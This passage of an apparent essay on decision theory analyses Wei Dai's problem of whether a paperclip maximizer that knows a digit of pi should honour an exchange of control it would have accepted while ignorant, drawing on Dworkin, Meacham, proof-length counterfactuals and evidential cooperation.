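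In another case, the agent was once ignorant and would have bound itself, but didn't get the chance. Perhaps Omega explained the rules on Monday, the agent worked out the digit on Tuesday, and nobody offered it a contract in between. The agent did want the exchange for a time, and the successor argument correctly describes what it would have built then, but it built nothing. If it now refuses, the argument shows that it is deciding in a way its Monday self would have replaced. Whether that is a fault depends on step 1.

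Finally, the agent may never have considered the deal before learning the fact. Dai's paperclip maximizer is close to this case, because it hears the digit as soon as it wakes up. No earlier version of it weighed the exchange and wanted it, so "you would have wanted" describes an agent that never existed.

The successor argument can still apply to such an agent if somebody built it. One commenter on Dai's post observed that a builder that wanted paperclips and couldn't compute the digit would have built a paperclip maximizer that accepts the deal. That seems right, but the staples maximizer would then have no need to argue, because the paperclip maximizer would hand over control by design. If a paperclip maximizer has to be persuaded, its builder evidently either didn't fit the commenter's description or was careless.

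A commenter on Slepnev's post drew a related distinction between asking what kind of AI to write and asking what decision theory to follow oneself. The commenter thought an unchanging logical prior was very likely the right answer to the first question, but the second, which Dai was asking, seemed much harder. The successor argument is convincing as advice to people building an AI. Applying it to an agent that has always known the mathematical fact requires assuming that the agent should obey instructions no one gave it.

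### Hypothetical contracts

Philosophers have long argued about contracts that nobody made, mainly because of John Rawls. Rawls proposed to test principles of justice by asking what people would choose in an "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choosers as lacking facts about the people they represent that are morally irrelevant to the choice. For example, they don't know those people's talents or tastes, so they can't favour principles that suit them.

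The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to one way of using this idea. In *The Original Position* (1973), he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one. In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know what it is worth and would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday, the owner discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make the owner sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even though it was luck that nobody made an offer on Monday.

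Dworkin distinguished antecedent interest, which depends on what a person knows when choosing, from actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it may be in your antecedent interest to sell your ticket on a longshot for twice what you paid. That doesn't make it fair for someone to take the ticket at that price when the horse is about to win. The exchange was in the paperclip maximizer's antecedent interest while it didn't know the digit. But the exchange is against its actual interest, and against its antecedent interest too once it knows the digit.

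Dworkin thought hypothetical agreement was sometimes relevant. Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. It is fair to point out that the second player would have agreed before the game to a rule that such hands be thrown in. According to Dworkin, this imagined agreement only draws attention to the real argument, which is that the rule is obviously fair and sensible.

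He also discussed a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. Whether the man would consent to a transfusion if he were awake matters because it shows what he wants at the time and in the circumstances of the decision. The staples maximizer's case fails this test, because the paperclip maximizer would say no if asked at the time of the decision, with what it knows then.

Dworkin was writing about fairness and coercion, whereas the staples maximizer claims that handing over control is right by the paperclip maximizer's own standard, the number of paperclips. Dworkin's poker example is still useful because it suggests looking for an argument that would work without the imagined deal. For a paperclip maximizer, that argument would have to be that agents disposed to hand over control get more paperclips.

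The painting example contains nothing like this, because Monday's buyer never made an offer and nobody's behaviour depended on whether the owner would sell on Wednesday. Suppose instead that a dealer who is an excellent judge of character pays $10,000 to owners whose paintings turn out to be worthless, but only if they would have sold a valuable one for $100. People who would sell might then do very well on average. The owner of a valuable painting would still lose by selling, and a court still shouldn't force the sale, but it would no longer be silly to ask whether one should be the sort of person who sells. Counterfactual mugging has this feature because Omega's payment depends on a prediction. Dai's problem has it only if the staples maximizer would have acted on a similar judgment about the paperclip maximizer.

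Economists usually treat this as a question of when to judge an arrangement. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compare six concepts of efficiency for groups whose members have incomplete information. Roughly, an arrangement is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The six concepts differ in when people's welfare is measured and whether their incentives are taken into account.

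In Dai's problem, efficiency depends on the stage at which one judges it. Before anyone knows the digit, keeping control is inefficient, because both maximizers expect more from the exchange. Once they know that the digit is odd, keeping control is efficient, because any change would leave the paperclip maximizer worse off. The exchange is also efficient at that point, because undoing it would leave the staples maximizer worse off. Efficiency therefore can't settle the dispute until someone decides which stage counts, and the two maximizers disagree about that.

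Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example of a rule that everyone may reject even though it is efficient given people's incentives. They call a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and show that some rules are both efficient and durable. In the exchange, by contrast, only the paperclip maximizer wants to drop the deal, while the staples maximizer supports it.

Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examines how the timing of a contract limits what people can achieve. If they can agree on a procedure before they learn their private information, there are reasons to expect an efficient result. If they learn it first, bargaining can reveal what they know, which may restrict what they can achieve. However, Crawford shows that under at least one set of rules for choosing a procedure, people who contract late can do as well as those who commit early.

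This doesn't rescue the exchange, because the maximizers have a different problem. Both know the digit, so neither has a secret for the bargaining to reveal, and the staples maximizer has nothing left to trade. Crawford's approach to late contracts does carry over. He asks what people can still agree on with the information they have, rather than treating them as bound by the contract they would have signed earlier.

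### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers who study sequences of choices distinguish two ways for an agent to handle a plan it will later want to abandon. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at each stage and considers only plans it will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out because it adopted it, even if another act would look better by then.

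Suppose the two maximizers can talk before they know the digit but can't enforce an agreement. A sophisticated paperclip maximizer foresees that if it gets control, it will keep it. It can promise the exchange, but a staples maximizer that understands how the other chooses won't believe the promise. Two resolute maximizers that recognize each other as resolute can promise the exchange and carry it out.

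A sophisticated chooser is consistent over time in the sense that it never makes a plan and then breaks it. But if it could rewrite itself before learning the digit, it would become something more like a resolute chooser. Slepnev's complaint is about this wish to be different, so it can apply even to an agent that keeps every plan it makes.

Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. Before the paperclip maximizer knows the digit, it can see that resolute agents do better. But when the time comes to hand over control, it has to act on a calculation that no longer describes its situation.

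Resoluteness doesn't help the staples maximizer in Dai's story. A resolute agent carries out the plans it has made, and the paperclip maximizer hasn't made one. The staples maximizer needs a theory under which an agent should carry out the plan it would have made. Meacham (2010) describes such a theory in *Binding and Its Consequences*.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Meacham starts with cases in which agents end up worse off because they can't bind themselves. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. Her choice about one piece has no effect on her choices about the others, so she gains by taking each piece whatever she does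 with the rest. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne don't blame standard decision theory for the result. They think rational agents can be exploited in this case because they can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this defence because Eve would be in a different situation if she could bind herself. The defence would be good if every way of deciding led to disaster in her actual situation, but some don't.

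A paperclip maximizer that refuses can make the same excuse, that it lost the benefit of the exchange only because nobody let it sign in time. If Meacham is right, this doesn't justify its way of deciding, because another way of deciding might have secured the exchange without a contract.

Meacham's example of a rule that saves Eve is cohesive decision theory. The agent considers strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision it might face, and gives each strategy S the value

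Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w).

Here w is a possible world, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence (degree of belief) in that world assuming the agent follows S, and iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave that world. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for the present situation. This is very close to being updateless. It requires no earlier plan or special willpower, and Meacham points out that this distinguishes it from the related proposals of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen.

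The theory seems to be exactly what the staples maximizer needs, but whether it applies depends on what counts as the agent's "initial" beliefs. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent happened to have. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. Even an agent that already knew the fact when it woke up can use those.

Meacham represents beliefs as probabilities over possibilities. If these possibilities are all logically possible, the digit is odd in every one of them, so even an agent with no evidence would be certain that it is odd and would refuse the exchange. Cohesive decision theory therefore supports paying in Nesov's original coin case, but supports the exchange in Dai's problem only if one adds a logical prior that treats an even digit as possible.

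Meacham also considers the complaint that it is only reasonable for an agent to act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at first. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means whatever standard decision theory recommends. That seems fair, but defending payment because it does better on average begs the question too. The average includes a world the agent knows is not its own, and the two sides disagree about whether that world should count. Meacham judges a theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct. By that standard, the coin case is hard to call, but demanding payment because 2+2=4 counts strongly against a theory.

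He doesn't claim that cohesive decision theory is correct, and he mentions an awkward consequence of it. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that she will probably drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory tells her to go. She would be safe at the bar if she could bind herself not to drink, but she can't. Acting as if one had bound oneself is therefore not always a good substitute for having done it.

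A further extension is meant to coordinate different agents. Each agent picks the combination of everyone's strategies that is best by its own utilities, then does its own part. In Dai's problem this wouldn't produce the exchange, even with a coin in place of the digit. The best combination for the paperclip maximizer is to keep control while the staples maximizer hands over its own, so the paperclip maximizer keeps control. The staples maximizer reasons in the same way, and neither hands over anything. Agents with opposed goals need some further reason to settle on the exchange.

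The table shows what a paperclip maximizer would do under each approach when it has control and knows the digit is odd, assuming that the staples maximizer would have done its part and that nothing enforces a deal.

| | It agreed to the exchange while ignorant | It was once ignorant but made no deal | It was never ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Keeps control | Keeps control | Keeps control |
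| Resolute choice | Hands it over | Keeps control | Keeps control |
| Cohesive theory with ordinary probabilities | Keeps control | Keeps control | Keeps control |
| Cohesive theory with a logical prior | Hands it over | Hands it over | Hands it over |

Only the last row supports the demand as the staples maximizer makes it. In that row, the logical prior replaces the actual deal that the resolute chooser relies on.

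### Refusing now and signing beforehand

Dai also asked whether an agent that rejects the demand would have to turn down the exchange when it didn't yet know the digit. It wouldn't, because an agent that always maximizes expected paperclips by its current information should sign a binding agreement while it doesn't know the digit, but refuse if it first hears of the idea after learning that the digit is odd. It follows the same rule in both cases, but with different information. Dworkin's ticket holder likewise has good reason to sell before the race and to keep the ticket when the horse is about to win.

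Such an agent will break the agreement if it isn't binding, and a staples maximizer that knows this has no reason to hand over control in return. The agent therefore needs some outside means of committing itself, and would accept very bad terms to get one. If a third party offered to enforce the exchange for 99% of whatever each side received from it, the paperclip maximizer would still expect 5 × 10^17 paperclips, a hundred million times more than it expects without the exchange.

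How serious this defect is depends on the alternatives. People routinely use contracts without concluding that they are irrational, and an agent that can easily bind itself loses very little by needing to. But an agent that can't bind itself, or that meets the staples maximizer too late, loses an enormous amount. An agent that is updateless about logic avoids this loss, but it has to give away a universe for the sake of a world it knows is impossible.

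The two kinds of agent would also become more alike over time. The paperclip maximizer may refuse over the millionth digit, but it is still in the position of the AI in Slepnev's argument for the infinitely many digits it hasn't computed. If it can rewrite itself, it should do so at once, so that it will honour any exchange of this kind that depends on a fact it doesn't yet know. From then on, it will hand over control in cases like Dai's, even after it has computed the digit. It will still refuse where it already knew the relevant fact when it rewrote itself, so whether it gives the staples maximizer the universe depends on whether it computed the millionth digit before or after the rewrite.

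## What the other party would have done if the digit were different

The exchange is worth something to the paperclip maximizer only if the staples maximizer would have handed over control had the digit been even. But a generous staples maximizer isn't enough. If it would have given control to any paperclip maximizer, including one that keeps everything when it wins, then keeping everything is still the better policy. What counts is how far the staples maximizer's choice depends on the paperclip maximizer's. Let r be the probability that it would have handed control to a paperclip maximizer that would do the same, and s the probability that it would have handed control to one that wouldn't. Judged ex ante at even odds, handing over is the better policy if

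½ × r × 10^20 > ½ × 10^10 + ½ × s × 10^20,

which means that r − s must be more than 10^-10. With logarithmic utility, r − s must be more than one half.

A strict maximizer therefore needs very little confidence in the other side. But r and s describe what would have happened if the digit had been even, so estimating them requires a counterlogical. On the standard philosophical theory, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and every sentence of this form counts as true. "The staples maximizer would have handed over control" and "it would have kept control" would then both be true.

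People do reason sensibly from some impossible suppositions. No program can decide in general whether other programs will halt, but computability theorists have definite answers about what else one could compute with a program that did. Such a program would let one decide which formulas are logically valid, but not which statements of arithmetic are true. The staples maximizer's demand, however, needs an account of counterlogicals that works for both a digit of pi and the behaviour of an agent.

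The account also has to work in both directions. In the even world, the staples maximizer would have to ask what the paperclip maximizer would have done if the digit had been odd. One participant in the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* noted that each world looks equally impossible from the other.

### Replacing the result of a calculation

Nesov offered a method when he introduced the logical version of counterfactual mugging. Suppose the digit in question is the 10,001st, which is 5, and the agent's program contains this instruction:

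`if Is_Odd(Pi(10001)) then Give("$100")`

Omega wants to know whether the agent would pay if the digit were even. Running the program doesn't answer this, because the program calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and pays. Omega therefore removes the test of the digit, puts in the answer the test would give for an even digit, and runs what is left:

`if false then Give("$100")`

The edited program doesn't pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000. Omega never has to imagine a different arithmetic, because the edited program is consistent, though it isn't the agent's own program.

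Nesov treated the coin in the same way, by replacing the result "heads" with "tails" in the agent's program. The place to make that change is obvious because the agent observes the result from outside. But an agent calculates a digit itself, and the calculation may be scattered through the program or written in an unrecognizable form. Nesov thought the right place could be identified from the meaning of the question, because an agent that can talk about the digit must have some procedure it is referring to. He also suggested varying the digit's position instead. Omega could change 10,001 to 10,000, where the digit really is 8. This avoids any falsehood, but it tests what the agent does about a different digit.

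To apply the method to Dai's problem, the paperclip maximizer would take the staples maximizer's program, replace its result for the digit with "even", put it in control and see what it does. If that program hands over control only to agents that would do the same, it will examine the paperclip maximizer's program with the digit set back to "odd". Each program then waits for the other to finish, so at least one of them needs a way to predict the other without running it in full.

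Dai objected that the method has no natural limit. He asked whether Nesov would still pay if the fact were the parity of 0, and how Omega could work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that the idea was the same, but that such a fact affects so much of an agent's thinking that the edit would be hard to make and far from obvious. Dai later decided that the question has no objective answer even for the 10,001st digit, because Omega's prediction depends on more or less arbitrary details of its own program. An agent that knew those details, and wanted the prize enough, would rewrite itself to get the right prediction. Dai concluded that if problems like this count, no way of deciding is reflectively consistent.

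A question from the same discussion shows what he meant by arbitrary: what is 13 × 3 if 3 × 3 is 8? Someone who multiplies column by column gets 38. A computer that multiplies in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so it is unclear what to change. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", since the supposition only makes sense once one has found the fact in a particular system. That is fair, but it means that two agents that always agree about arithmetic can have different counterlogicals.

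### Being told that a digit is even

Dai contrasted this with asking what an agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even, which does have an objective answer. One can find it by running the agent's unedited program with that message as input. This works even if the message is false, because hearing a false message is an ordinary event.

Defined this way, the prediction can matter even to an agent that cares only about the real world. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whatever the digit is, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on being told the opposite parity. An agent that pays whichever parity it is told is certain to finish $9,900 ahead, while one that never pays gets nothing. This shows that a predictor can respond to what you would do in an impossible situation without doing anything mysterious. It doesn't settle whether to pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, where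 an agent that pays on an even digit gets nothing back.

Dai's maximizers check what they are told. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argued that this makes the logical version of the problem ill-defined. If the digit is odd, one can't ask what you would do after verifying that it was even, because verifying it would have shown that it was odd. One could ask what you would do if your calculation malfunctioned, but that is a question about how you act when your mind is unreliable. The same problem arises if one runs the staples maximizer's program with the message that the digit is even and that it has control. When its calculator shows that the digit is odd, it will conclude that Omega is lying or that something has broken. What it does next is unlikely to show whether it would have kept its side of the exchange.

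### Preferring the shorter proof

The same discussion produced a rule that doesn't require anyone to edit a program, which is to believe the conclusion with the shorter proof. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false premise, so when the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". But one proof may be much shorter. If the agent's program pays whenever Omega asks, a few lines are enough to prove that it pays if the digit is even. Proving that it refuses requires calculating a million digits of pi, showing that the premise is false and deriving the conclusion from the contradiction. Under this rule, Omega should treat the agent as one that pays.

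The rule can't strongly favour both conclusions at once. Anyone who has a proof of each can put them together and show that the premise is false, so

length of the proof that the digit is odd ≤ length of the first proof + length of the second + a few lines.

If proving the digit's value takes a long proof and the first conclusion takes a short one, the second conclusion must take a long one. The rule also removes the need to find the right place to edit. Wherever an agent keeps its calculator, a short proof that the calculator works correctly is enough to derive from the false premise that it displays the false digit.

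The rule gives no usable answer when the fact is very easy to prove. From the premise that 1+1=3, one can derive in a couple of lines both that the agent pays and that it refuses. A commenter asked why an agent should lose the prize because the digits of pi turned out to have very short proofs, which it could do nothing about. The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have precommitted to anything that depended on 1≠1, because they would have known the answer beforehand.

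This reply distinguishes the millionth digit from 1+1=2, but proof length doesn't depend on what anyone has found out. The digit still has a long proof after the paperclip maximizer has run its calculator, so the rule would still give an answer about the even world. Another commenter suggested measuring proofs with additional theorems as axioms, so that agents in different situations might disagree about what depends on what. If the digit itself is one of those theorems, the premise "the digit is even" leads to a contradiction in one line, and an informed paperclip maximizer can reason about the even world no better than about a world where 1+1=3. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to set the knowledge aside, since one has to decide that before measuring the proofs.

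Slepnev later tried the idea with explicit programs, in the discussion under Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*. The agent looks only for short proofs. Omega looks for medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent. Settling the coin takes a long proof. The agent finds a short proof that paying yields a total of $9,900 over the two cases, −$100 in one and $10,000 in the other. It can't find a better result for refusing, so it pays.

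Slepnev saw a serious flaw in this. The reader knows that the coin is hard, but the agent doesn't. For all it can prove, Omega might find a medium-length proof that the "pay" case is false. "If that case holds, the agent pays" would then follow trivially, and Omega would reward every agent, including those that refuse. So the agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. One response was that an agent could guess from experience that a coin is hard, even if it can't prove this. Slepnev accepted that this might work for an agent that uses probabilities.

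Garrabrant turned the rule into the conjecture that a conclusion with a much shorter proof than its opposite is always a legitimate counterfactual consequence. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible actions. Action 2 gives it 5. Action 1 gives it 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The agent takes action 1 only if the axioms prove that doing so would give it 10.

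The axioms are consistent, as far as anyone can tell, so action 1 would surely give the agent 10. Yet there is a short proof that it would give 0. If the agent takes action 1, its search must have succeeded, so the axioms prove that it gets 10 and therefore prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that, so the agent gets 0. Each step is valid, but the argument works backwards from the action to the search that caused it. Someone who asks what would happen if the agent took action 1 wants to hold the causes fixed and follow the effects.

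*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports that a revised conjecture also had a counterexample. These failures may not matter much when the premise is about a digit of pi, because nothing in Dai's story causes the digit. But the paperclip maximizer also has to work out what follows from its own decision to hand over control, and the rule gave the wrong answer for that kind of supposition. *Counterfactual Induction* has since described a way to use proof length to assign definite values to statements about impossible worlds, which required generalizing ordinary probability. Definite values would let two agents make the same calculation, though both could still be wrong about what the other would have done.

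*Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (Demski, 2015) proposes a practical standard, under which the correct notion of a logical counterfactual is the one an agent would modify itself to have. This seems sensible for an agent alone with a fixed problem. With two maximizers, the notion each would want probably depends on the notion the other uses to judge it.

### A simulation with altered mathematics

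If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent with altered reasoning about the digit, the agent may be that copy. Dai noticed this in reply to Nesov and concluded that the agent should act as if it didn't know the digit. The argument Demski recalls from Garrabrant relies on the same doubt. With a payment of $100 and a prize of $10,000, an agent that knows the digit should pay if the chance that it is the copy is above about 1%.

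The argument would have a dramatic effect on the paperclip maximizer. Doubts about its calculator gave it no reason to hand over control, but if there is a chance z that it is a simulation, run by a staples maximizer that has control in the even world and is deciding whether to give it up, then handing over is better when

z × 10^20 > (1−z) × 10^10.

A chance of about one in ten billion is enough. With logarithmic utility, the chance has to be more than one in three.

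The paperclip maximizer probably shouldn't assign even the smaller figure. Omega runs simulations because the thought experiment says it does. A staples maximizer that already has control would lose 10^10 staples by giving it away, so it has no reason to test anyone unless it suspects that it is itself a simulation. Two maximizers might keep the exchange going if each suspected this, but they would have no reason to start if neither did. A strict maximizer that acted on chances of one in ten billion would also be easy to exploit, because anyone could ask it to hand over the universe and justify the request with a story about simulations.

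Demski, commenting under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, wondered whether an agent should be expected to do well against this kind of tampering. The test is fair if Omega shows a copy evidence that the agent expects it might see itself, but unfair if Omega gives the copy a completely different prior, because nobody can generally do well when someone may edit their brain at will. An agent that foresaw such a test might want to rewrite itself, but it might also rewrite itself in response to a threat, and wanting to do so under pressure isn't always a sign of a bad decision theory.

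Demski then considered whether the agent might bargain with its edited copy. The copy controls whether the real agent gets a million dollars, and from the copy's point of view, the real agent has the same power over it. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma between two agents that reason alike, so they might both pay. They would still refuse if the outcome in which Omega pays out seemed very unlikely from the start, because an Omega that offers such terms is a "cheapskate".

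### How many suppositions one bet contains

Garrabrant also worked through a case in which one can count the suppositions. The number 2^65536, which equals a tower of five 2s, starts with a 2. Omega's program calculates this first digit. If it is even, Omega asks you for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays you $9, provided it predicts you would have paid the $10 had the digit been even. You know the digit, and you can read Omega's program.

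First you consider the world as it is, where paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. Next you suppose that the digit is odd. You can't simply rely on Omega's program here, because Omega might not exist in that world, and then you probably shouldn't pay. If Omega does exist there and runs the same program, it will suppose that the digit is even and consider what you would do. Garrabrant assumes that this second supposition exactly reverses yours, so Omega ends up looking at the real you. In the odd world, paying is then worth $9 and refusing is worth $0.

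You still have to decide how much weight each world deserves. Neither world can settle this, because each is certain from its own point of view. Garrabrant's last step is to suppose that you didn't know the first digit and ask what probability you would give it. By Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of numbers, the chance of an even one is 39.11%. Paying is therefore worth

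0.3911 × (−$10) + 0.6089 × $9 ≈ $1.57,

so you should pay. At even odds it would be worth −$0.50 and you should refuse, which means that the whole decision rests on the last supposition.

Dai's figures are so lopsided that a strict maximizer can almost ignore the weights once both worlds count. The difficult step for the paperclip maximizer is Garrabrant's assumption that the two suppositions reverse each other. The paperclip maximizer starts from an odd digit and imagines an even one, and the staples maximizer it imagines has to start from an even digit and imagine an odd one. If they change different things when they imagine the other digit, the staples maximizer may be imagining a paperclip maximizer that differs from the real one. The real one's decision would then have no effect on the staples maximizer.

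### When the same behaviour earns different rewards

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) argues more generally against counterlogicals, using an agent based on an inductor. An inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by pooling the bets of a huge number of smaller programs, called traders. Some traders calculate a digit by a familiar method, some by a method that nobody has invented yet, and some in encrypted form. Others estimate it by random sampling, or check themselves constantly and report an error if anyone changes a bit. To make the inductor assign high probability to a false digit, Omega would have to falsify the results of all these traders. Each false result would require others until Omega was falsifying the whole of mathematics, so there is no clean counterlogical for such an agent.

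Omega could change only the calculations it can find. Suppose the digit is 1, and Omega pays agents that would have given it money if the digit were 0. Agents A and B both know the digit, and reason that promising to pay on a 0 costs nothing because they will never have to do it. Omega finds and changes most of the calculations that B's traders use to get the digit, but misses most of those that A's traders use because they are obscure.

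| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| What it believes about the digit in reality | It is 1 | It is 1 |
| What its edited copy believes | It is still 1 | It is 0 |
| What the copy does when Omega asks for money | Pays, since the situation can't be real | Refuses, since the loss looks real |
| What the agent receives | The prize | Nothing |

The two agents behave identically in the real world. A gets the prize only because of how it does its sums, so *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, and that such problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds. (It also argues that an agent should use any knowledge that the predictor leaves unchanged.)

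The example shows that the right answer can depend on an agent's internal design as well as on its behaviour, but it does not rule out every counterlogical. An agent with one calculator in a known place is easy to edit, as Nesov's example shows, and the staples maximizer might be such an agent.

It also gives the paperclip maximizer a reason to be suspicious. A staples maximizer built like agent A would recognize that the supposed even world isn't real. It would "give up" control there because nothing would be at stake and it would like the paperclip maximizer to think well of it. The paperclip maximizer wants to know what a staples maximizer would do if it really believed it was giving away 10^10 staples. Once both know that the digit is odd, any staples maximizer loses nothing by saying it would have been generous, so its word is very weak evidence.

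### Partners who really exist

One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought the paperclip maximizer should hand over control because of similar games elsewhere, not because of logical uncertainty. A large enough reality presumably contains a vast number of these games, and in about half of them a staples maximizer controls a universe that is better for paperclips. If agents that reason alike all hand over control, the paperclip maximizer gets a great many real paperclips in those universes.

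*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) provides a model of such cooperation. The agents live in parts of reality that can't affect one another, so they can neither talk nor enforce an agreement. Each has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances. When everyone follows a given plan, an agent of type t expects

u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here n is the number of agents, p(t′ | t) is the probability an agent of type t assigns to another agent being of type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility an agent of type t′ produces for an agent of type t. The sum runs over all types. If n is large, what the agent does for itself hardly matters compared with what the others do. A type then benefits from a compromise if it gains more from other types compromising than it loses from its own type compromising, with each type weighted by how common the agent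 believes it to be.

Dai's numbers fit this easily. Let x be the share of games in which the roles are reversed. For large n, a paperclip maximizer gains if everyone hands over control when

x × 10^20 > (1−x) × 10^10.

This condition has the same form as the one for the exchange before anyone knew the digit, but with the share of reversed games replacing the probability that the digit is even. If there are a million games and one in a thousand is reversed, everyone produces about 10^23 paperclips in total by cooperating and about 10^16 by keeping control. With logarithmic utility in each universe, x must be above one third.

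The paperclip maximizer's decision can't cause anyone elsewhere to cooperate. It can only be evidence about what similar agents decide, which is why Treutlein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program. Evidential decision theory and some other theories take such evidence into account. If each agent takes the others' choices as given, the only equilibrium in this model is for each to pursue only its own values. The argument therefore replaces a dispute about impossible worlds with a better-understood one about whether to count one's own choice as evidence.

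It also requires agents that care about paperclips or staples in universes they will never see, and that are similar enough for one's decision to be evidence about another's. Their aims must also leave something to trade. The same commenter pointed out that an agent that wants paperclips minus staples gains nothing from cooperating with one that wants staples minus paperclips, because whatever one gains, the other loses. Treutlein leaves open what counts as the outcome without a deal, since nobody actually bargains, and what happens when a subgroup can do better by leaving the general compromise for one of its own. These problems are easier to handle in an even swap between two mirror-image types.

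There must also be reversed games, in which the staples maximizer gets control. A coin would satisfy this condition automatically, but the millionth digit of pi is odd in every universe. If Omega played exactly Dai's game everywhere, paperclip maximizers would always get control. Reversed games exist only if Omega varies the digit or sometimes gives the staples maximizer control when the digit is odd. Commenters on both Dai's and Slepnev's posts noted that much depends on how Omega chose its question. One commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* proposed that you should cooperate if Omega used a quantum coin to select which digit to check. If Omega deliberately picked an odd digit, the answer depends on its reason for doing so.

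Cooperation is easier to defend when the partners actually exist, but this changes the problem. The paperclip maximizer can know the digit and still hand over control, because it expects actual paperclips in return. Those paperclips come from others, so it doesn't matter what the staples maximizer in front of it would have done. One of Dai's readers noticed that if the two really decide alike, the paperclip maximizer should offer control without being asked, as soon as it learns from Omega or from astronomy that its universe is better for staples. If the universe it controls is the only one, as Nesov thought the thought experiment required, then x is zero and it should keep control, unless it counts the paperclips it would have received if the digit were even.

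## How much knowledge to set aside, from the millionth digit of pi to 1+1=2

If the paperclip maximizer counts the paperclips it would have received had the digit been even, it then has to decide which other mathematical facts to treat as unknown, because for almost any such fact one can describe an agent that doesn't know it. Dai's question about 1+1=2 is easier to approach in steps, through four versions of the story in which Omega gives the paperclip maximizer control for a different reason each time.

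- The millionth digit of pi is odd. Nobody can tell this by thinking about it for a minute, but a computer can quickly work it out.
- The first digit of pi is odd. Pi lies between 3 and 4, because a regular hexagon drawn inside a circle has a perimeter of three diameters, and a square drawn around the circle has a perimeter of four.
- The number 10,000 is even, which anyone can see from its last digit.
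- One plus one is two.

The staples maximizer can make the same speech in every version. In the last one, it would say that the paperclip maximizer, before it knew that 1+1=2, would have wanted to agree to exchange control.

This is a problem because the principle behind the speech, that an agent should keep the deals it would have made without knowing some logical fact, puts no limit on the facts it covers. Someone who accepts it for the millionth digit must either accept it for all four facts or point to a relevant difference between them. That difference has to come from the reason for honouring the exchange over the millionth digit, so it isn't enough that the last case is embarrassing.

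Treating 1+1=2 as merely very probable doesn't help, because a strict maximizer wants the exchange even at very long odds. Suppose it gave a one-in-a-billion chance to 1+1 being something else. It would then expect 10^-9 × 10^20 = 10^11 paperclips from the exchange, and only about 10^10 without it. It is also unclear where such a probability would come from, because five of the ten possible digits of pi are odd, but there is no similar list of things that 1+1 might have been.

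### Ignorance that somebody really had

One commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* suggested going back to the first moment when somebody could have made a general precommitment. The commenter thought that for an AI this is when its programmer writes it, so the AI should be unsure of whatever the programmer was unsure of. On this view, a programmer who knows the first digit of pi but not the millionth should write an AI that honours deals about the millionth digit but not the first.

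This rule gives sensible answers for all four facts, since anyone who can write a program knows all of them except the millionth digit of pi. It also fits the successor argument, in which a builder who doesn't know the fact gains from building an agent that honours the deal. But it makes a lot depend on accidents. The digits of pi are easy to look up, so one programmer may have looked up the millionth and another may not. Their AIs could then have the same aims and the same knowledge, yet one would keep the universe and the other would give it away. The rule also doesn't apply to people, who have no programmer.

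An agent could instead set aside only the facts that it once didn't know itself. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Open problem* that a fact does no harm if the agent knows it from the outset. Such an agent won't pay Omega over that fact, but it never wanted to. Facts it learns later cause trouble because what the agent wants after learning them conflicts with what it wanted before.

Here, the reason for honouring the deal limits how much knowledge to set aside. If an agent should honour the deal because it shouldn't want to replace its own way of deciding, the only facts it might have to set aside are ones it has learned. A machine that starts with working arithmetic has no earlier self that would have made a deal over 1+1=2.

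This is harder to apply to people, because every adult once didn't know that 1+1=2. A baby's ignorance presumably doesn't matter, since a baby can't want a deal it can't understand. But a six-year-old may be able to add and understand a simple swap without knowing whether 10,000 is even, or what pi is. Whether adults should honour the deals they would have made at six depends on how far back they should look, and Benson-Tilsen's point doesn't settle that.

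### What the two sides have in common

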